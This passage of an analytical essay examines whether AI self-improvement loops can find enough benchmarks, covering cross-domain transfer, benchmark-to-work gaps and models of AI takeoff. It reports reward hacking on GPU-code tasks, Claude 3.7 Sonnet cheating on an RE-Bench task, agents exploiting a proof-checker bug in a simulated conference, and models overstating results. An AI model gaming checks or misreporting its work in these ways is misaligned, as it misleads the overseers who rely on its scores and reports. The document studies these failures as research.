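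The weather result is good evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar subject, though it comes from a single task. That task still involved editing code to raise a score, so the result doesn't show that the agent would be better at tasks without a clear measure of success. The gains were also uneven, since the earlier version beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

The researchers also tested for reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote faster code for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. The starting agent failed this check in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. The human-built agent failed in 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent. The loop had not selected agents for avoiding reward hacking, so the decline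 suggests that selecting on private data can reduce it.

It is less clear whether the improved agent is better at running the loop itself. Srikanth and colleagues put a partly evolved agent in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much.

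None of these loops changed the underlying model, so the gains came from better use of abilities it already had. To find out whether practice on one benchmark gives a model abilities that help with others, researchers have to study the models themselves.

### What a common factor means

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the best weighted sum accounts for a share

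(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the total variation. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, this is about 81%.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found similar numbers for 96 model configurations scored on 12 benchmarks (one model can have several configurations with different reasoning settings). The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and found that one factor accounted for 75%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half in a more varied collection.

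Correlated benchmark scores don't show that training a model on one benchmark will improve it on the rest. Suppose that practice in coding never helps with maths, or the reverse. A company spends money on both every year, and its models score 20% on both tests in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. The scores correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all the variation, but that factor only reflects how much work the company has put into each model.

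Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world, where a single underlying ability determines how well models do at everything. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. Psychologists have long debated a similar question about people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that a common factor in people's test scores might be a real mental capacity, or it might only summarise many separate ones.

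Release dates explain some of the pattern in AI scores, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the main factor accounted for 59.6% of the benchmarks' shared variation, down from 74.5%. The estimated change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The link with date also doesn't rule out general ability, because improvements in that ability may be why newer models are better at everything.

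There are also hints of specialisation in Epoch AI's second component, which separates models good at computer-based agent tasks from models good at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at maths. Epoch AI treats this as only weak evidence for the contingent world, partly because the component was of borderline significance.

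Krakauer found that the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. Four models are too few to show that general ability has split into separate skills.

The common factor is still useful for measurement. In Zhu's set, an average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in four benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tool use. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. Someone choosing between models can therefore learn a lot from a few scores. But a self-improvement loop depends on what happens when a model is trained on one of those benchmarks, and finding that out requires an experiment.

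### Training on one subject and testing on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran such an experiment with two open models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each of six subjects, they trained a separate copy of the model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six subjects.

Maths, coding and science scores rose readily when the model practised on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program would do without running it improved little unless the model practised on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues think the model had seen a lot of maths, code and science before reinforcement learning began, so practice on another subject could bring out abilities it already had, but it had to learn the less familiar skills directly.

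*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern. Training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on maths or science left it at roughly 30%. On a separate puzzle test, training on other subjects helped little or not at all.

Cheng and colleagues also tried removing problems that were too easy or looked faulty. Training on the harder set improved results within a subject but reduced transfer to other subjects. A self-improvement loop that always moved to harder maths benchmarks might therefore gain less general ability than one that kept some easier problems.

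Studies disagree about whether training on maths helps with coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training on either maths or code improved both. The studies used different models and training methods, and answer format may also explain part of the disagreement. In the first study, a model trained on code sometimes answered other questions in a format the grader couldn't parse. This could lower its score without any loss of knowledge, just as fixing the format could raise scores in *Hyperagents*.

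Transfer can also appear where it seems unlikely. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), training a model on games barely improved its performance on them but raised its algebra results by 21.8%. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, but the scores of those trained in BabyAI, a small grid world with simple instructions, fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A self-improvement loop that measured only BabyAI scores would not have detected this drop.

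These experiments show that transfer between subjects happens but is hard to predict, at least for small models. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that most open research on training agents uses a single subject, typically code or maths. Leading companies train much larger models on far more varied tasks. Mechanize expects this variety to produce broad transfer, as it did when models learned from text, but the public experiments are too small to test that prediction.

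Cheng and colleagues trained models on all six subjects together, and these models beat the best comparable open models by about 7% to 8% on average. But the tests covered the same six subjects, so the results show that one model can learn several subjects at once, not that this training helps it with new ones.

### Benchmark scores and paid work

Even perfect transfer between benchmarks would be of limited use if high scores didn't lead to useful work. Reed reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable code for about 40% of the problems.

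This makes the score a poor estimate of usefulness, but it may still be a good guide to improvement. If the agent had previously scored 40%, and maintainers would have rejected half of those solutions too, the agent would now produce twice as much acceptable code, in line with its score. The score would be a poor guide if the rejected share grew as the loop searched for higher scores. If maintainers rejected three quarters of the solutions at 80%, the agent would be no more useful than it was at 40%.

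People have often expected too much from high benchmark scores. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently difficult to turn into a test. Greg Burnham was more optimistic: he thinks a good score is reliable evidence that a model can do similar tasks, and that people go wrong by assuming it can do much more.

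Burnham's example is GDPval, where models get all the documents they need and usually produce another document. At the time of the podcast, models had nearly saturated it without automating the occupations it covers. His colleague Florian Brand compares the tasks to fixing bugs, which AI can do without replacing a software engineer.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work because it uses freelance projects that clients had already paid people to complete. Many involve images, video or other media. A human grader sees the client's instructions, the work the client accepted and the AI's version, and judges whether the client would probably have accepted the AI's version too. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing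 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The gap between scores and paid work can therefore close quickly, but the index also shows that exam results are a poor predictor of success on whole projects. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra succeeds on about 21% of the projects, although it had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. The index also became a target once it was public, and companies may have trained their models on similar projects. The rise could come from better general ability, practice on this kind of work, or both.

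### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation for the gap on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He was puzzled that models could do so well on difficult evaluations while making elementary mistakes in ordinary use. A coding model might fix one bug but introduce another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

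Sutskever's explanation has two parts. Researchers want good results when they release a model, so they design training to improve its evaluation scores. The models then generalise too poorly for this training to help much elsewhere. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. He would expect a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

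If Sutskever is right, a succession of benchmarks could make the problem worse, because each new benchmark would give researchers another target to train for. The cross-domain experiments partly support his argument. Practice in one subject sometimes failed to help with others, but it helped too often for the comparison with the first student to fit completely.

Burnham's comments on the podcast suggest that training for a benchmark is useful even if nothing transfers, as long as the benchmark consists of work that people want done. A model that learned only to complete freelance projects would still be valuable to freelancers' clients. He also points out that coding agents have become useful for many tasks that don't closely resemble public benchmarks, though he concedes that companies may have achieved this by privately training on many more kinds of task.

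Sutskever's objection is therefore strongest against benchmarks that measure a proxy, such as an exam used to gauge scientific ability, and weaker against benchmarks made of real work, though these are usually slower and more expensive to score.

Burnham suggests testing for generality by keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, perhaps one of routine office work and one of new video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. Even then, a company might have bought training tasks that happened to resemble one of them. The operators of a self-improvement loop can more easily avoid this problem, because they know what the system has trained on and can choose held-out tasks unlike any of it.

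### Could enough narrow skills add up to general ability?

If the contingent world is the real one, a model has to learn every skill separately. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, but developers would have to pay for every improvement. A user might then be unable to tell a generally able system from one that had practised almost every task the user could think of.

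The number of training tasks needed depends on how common the remaining tasks are. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A system that had learned the 1,000 most common kinds could handle about 52% of requests. Learning 10,000 would raise this to 68%, and learning 100,000 would raise it to 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills adds only 16 points, so each further improvement would require far more training tasks. Transfer would reduce the number needed, because learning one kind of task would also cover some similar kinds.

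Filling in many small gaps could produce a sudden improvement on whole projects without any new general ability. If a project has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 69% of the time will complete about 2.5% of projects. At 92% per step, it will complete about 43%. That is roughly the rise on the Remote Labor Index.

A long enough series of narrow skills could therefore amount to general ability in practice, as long as the work stays much the same. If an unfamiliar job came up, a generally able worker could learn it from a few examples, while a system with only narrow skills would need another round of training.

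A self-improvement loop needs a much shorter list, because it only has to be good at improving AI. AIDE²'s results suggest that practice on a few kinds of AI research can help with others. But research creates new kinds of work. If the loop invented a different way to train models, it might need skills that no earlier benchmark had tested. It would then have to wait for someone to write a suitable target, or learn the new work while doing it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

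## Benchmark design in models of AI takeoff

Models of AI takeoff estimate how much progress would speed up once AI systems did the research, so they are a natural place to look for any slowdown from waiting for new targets. Most of them include researchers, computing power and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but have no separate input for designing evaluations. A simple calculation shows why this omission could matter.

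### When one part of research stays slow

Suppose that designing evaluations takes 20% of research time and stays at human speed, while AI makes everything else ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 20 spent on evaluation design and 8 on the rest. Research as a whole runs about 3.6 times faster, and evaluation design now takes up 71% of the time.

If a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent on evaluation design, making the other work ten times faster cuts the total to 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Doubling the speed of evaluation design as well cuts it to 18 days, a speed-up of about 5.6. Making the other work instantaneous instead would still leave 20 days of evaluation design, a speed-up of only 5. These results depend heavily on the assumption that evaluation design takes 20% of research time. If it took only 5%, the first speed-up would be 6.9 instead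 of 3.6.

Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two are the 80% and the factor of ten in this example. The strength of the bottleneck depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists often describe this with a formula like

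speed-up = (0.2e^ρ + 0.8r^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where e is the speed of evaluation design, r is the speed of everything else, and ρ is higher when one can more easily replace the other. Setting ρ to −1 gives the same answers as counting days. The table shows other cases, all with the rest of research running ten times faster.

| Can other work replace evaluation design? | Evaluation design at human speed | Evaluation design twice as fast |
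|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ρ → −∞) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Fairly well (ρ → 0) | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 8.2 | 8.4 |

A self-improvement loop has some substitutes for new benchmarks. It can run an old benchmark more times to detect smaller gains, or have a model choose edits by reading the code, as ELITE did. But once every version gets a perfect score, more runs can't show which version is better. Substitution may therefore be easy at first and much harder later, which would move the loop up the table.

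A company could also move people into evaluation design after AI took over their other work. If 20 of its 100 researchers designed evaluations and the other 80 joined them, evaluation design might go five times faster, and the overall speed-up would be 8.3. This assumes that speed increases in proportion to the number of people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for a similar assumption, that research can absorb any number of extra researchers.

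Over a longer period, the slow part could determine whether progress accelerates at all. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* describes a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly, but only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part, growth stays steady.

### AI 2027 and its successor

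AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In its *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and at lower cost. One of their methods starts with RE-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks resemble the engineering work at AI companies. They forecast when models will saturate it, then add time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and the real job.

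They count a score of 1.5, which they think is about the level of the best human, as saturation. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best model at the time scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The table gives median estimates of how many months each gap would take after that at the 2024 rate of progress. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

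| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The gap in the third row involves evaluation. Before it, every task comes with clear instructions and tests. To cross it, the AI must do the same work from a vague description, without being given tests. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much worse agents did on RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the one with the best score. This gap makes up about 14% of the sum of Lifland's medians and about a quarter of the sum of FutureSearch's, where it is the largest gap.

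The forecast therefore treats evaluation as a skill that AI lacks, and a system that crosses this gap in the model never has to cross it again. But a self-improvement loop needs new targets each time it saturates a benchmark. To include this need, the model would have to allow for a delay that can occur repeatedly.

The forecasters had to leave out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks before using the benchmark. A model could do well on one by luck if it had enough attempts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other.

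FutureSearch's forecasters roughly accepted the saturation date, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, so their later forecast comes mainly from the gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the method, arguing that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires and so discover more gaps after AI has crossed the first ones. The list of gaps is in effect a succession of benchmarks planned in advance, and the objection resembles Lehman and Stanley's doubts about identifying stepping stones beforehand. The "anything else" row makes a single, partial allowance for gaps discovered later.

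The successor, the AI Futures Model, no longer starts from a saturated benchmark. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extrapolates from the length of tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). The update gives uplift the most weight.

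A simplified version subtracts 1 from the uplift and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. One author estimates that uplift is now 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Uplift is measured on real work, so it doesn't saturate like a benchmark. But it reflects everything that helps or hinders engineers, including the quality of their tests, so extrapolating it assumes that evaluation will keep improving fast enough to sustain the trend. One author raises a related concern about "epistemics and alignment", which would include whether a system reaches sound conclusions and reports them honestly. Weaknesses in these areas have already reduced uplift, and the trend could slow if epistemics and alignment improve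 more slowly than technical skill and technical skill can't compensate.

Coding uplift also covers only part of research. If engineers do 80% of the work four times faster but still design evaluations, the other 20%, at the old speed, research as a whole runs only 2.5 times faster. The full model represents the later stages of takeoff partly through "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments. The authors had overlooked the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, and adding it made takeoff somewhat slower. The model has no separate term for building new evaluations, but that delay could be added in the same way. The authors acknowledge that there may be similar delays they haven't thought of, and to allow for these, one of them assumes a 25% chance that the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can't take less than six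 months.

### Models of the whole feedback loop

Other models address whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or money from outside. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from the research group Forethought, considers three feedback loops separately. It gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would be enough to sustain the acceleration. The chance is about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Benchmark design belongs mainly to the software loop, which has the lowest odds of the three.

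*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines feedback loops in one model. Research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

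Evaluation design would be part of software research, so fully automating that research assumes that AI designs the evaluations too. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI automates tasks fast enough. This leaves open whether AI in a self-improvement loop will learn to design good evaluations as quickly as it learns the rest of the work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the software loop from current data. Their main inputs are human researchers, AI capabilities, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They multiply three quantities:

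- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is more than 1. They put the first at 1 and the third at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The second, the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, would then have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that it has been 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

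That conclusion is fragile because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. How easily results can be evaluated could also affect the 9%, because that figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designs for new models, which take more effort to test.

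Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closest to giving evaluation its own place. The model asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next development cycle. It calculates a reproduction number,

R = χa / σ,

where a is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The share of the potential gain that reaches the next system is χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure. AI-written improvements can be lost at several stages, including evaluation, training and deployment. If R is above 1, gains grow from one cycle to the next.

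In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, σ starts at 2, and half of the potential gain gets through (χ = 0.5), so R starts at 0.75. As AI improves, χ rises towards 1 and R reaches about 1.06, before research becomes so hard that R falls again. If poor evaluation kept χ from rising above 0.7, R would peak at 0.96 and the loop would never amplify its gains. In another scenario, a is 15, and R starts at 3.75 even though half of the potential gain is lost. Evaluation therefore determines whether the loop amplifies its gains when the feedback is fairly weak, but not when it is very strong. Nobody has measured a or χ, and Burtsev chose the values to illustrate different cases.

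Evaluation can also lengthen the development cycle. In this model, a gain can multiply by only about R per cycle, however fast the research becomes. If R is 2 and a cycle takes half a year, as Burtsev assumes, gains can at most quadruple in a year. If waiting for new evaluations lengthened the cycle to a year, they could only double.

### Could self-improvement fizzle out for lack of evaluation?

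In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that a succession of benchmarks could replace open-endedness in AI self-improvement. Their Google DeepMind report considers how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. Leibo, a co-author, helped to name the "problem problem". Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, partly because feedback and evaluation may not scale fast enough at the required quality.

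They call this the Evaluation Problem. It includes saturation, reward hacking and people's inability to check superhuman work quickly enough. In one study they describe, AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

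Genewein and colleagues suggest two remedies. AI could create the benchmarks, but nobody knows how to build a finite set that measures general intelligence above the human level. Or a system could pursue an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but results would come rarely, so the loop would receive little feedback. They leave open whether the Evaluation Problem will stop progress or only slow it, and list it alongside other possible obstacles, such as shortages of data, money and energy.

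AI researchers mention some of those other obstacles more often than evaluation design. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Evaluation design was not a separate category, but it came up in other forms. A researcher at a leading AI company said that a model had to be able to rank its own answers before it could improve itself, and that once it could rank them, human time would no longer be a major constraint.

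Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was validation, since AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good. A PhD student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

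These interviews are weak evidence about which limit matters most. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and counted how often a subject came up instead of asking participants to rank the limits. The interviews also took place before models saturated tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4, so researchers might worry more about evaluation now.

### How many targets does a takeoff need?

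The Evaluation Problem is hardest for general intelligence, but a self-improvement loop only has to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make AI useful elsewhere in the economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate by itself depends only on the narrow abilities. A loop might therefore improve a lot with a few targets, such as training-speed records and loss on held-out text, even if nobody could write a good benchmark for law or management.

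This is a good reply to the demand for benchmarks in every field. But the same paper explains how a loop with few targets could have a "growth spurt" and then stall. Some targets are close to a ceiling. If the code that runs on AI chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

The neglected parts of the work can also end up using most of the compute. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI has a good target for only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute to a tenth reduces the total to 55%, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50%. Someone then has to find a target for the other stage, which may have been neglected because its results are hard to check. A takeoff might need only a few targets at a time, but they would have to change over time.

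A suitable target also does not guarantee progress. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They had a clear goal and thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A newer benchmark would not have removed this limit, because the models were still far from reaching the target they had. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up, but this was a lesser problem.

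Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI has become better at inventing such a method.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different limit. Their agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. This suggests the agents struggled more with judging what would count as a good answer than with engineering. Weak ideas may also have contributed, and two questions are too few to show how common the problem is. A better evaluator could have helped if it captured what the original authors were looking for.

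People chose the research question in both experiments, so neither tested whether AI can decide what to work on next. But the experiments suggest that the value of faster benchmark design depends on how good AI is at the rest of research. In the earlier example, if AI made the other 80% of the work only 1.5 times faster, doubling the speed of evaluation design would raise the overall speed-up from about 1.4 to 1.6. If AI made that other work ten times faster, the same doubling would raise the overall speed-up from about 3.6 to 5.6.
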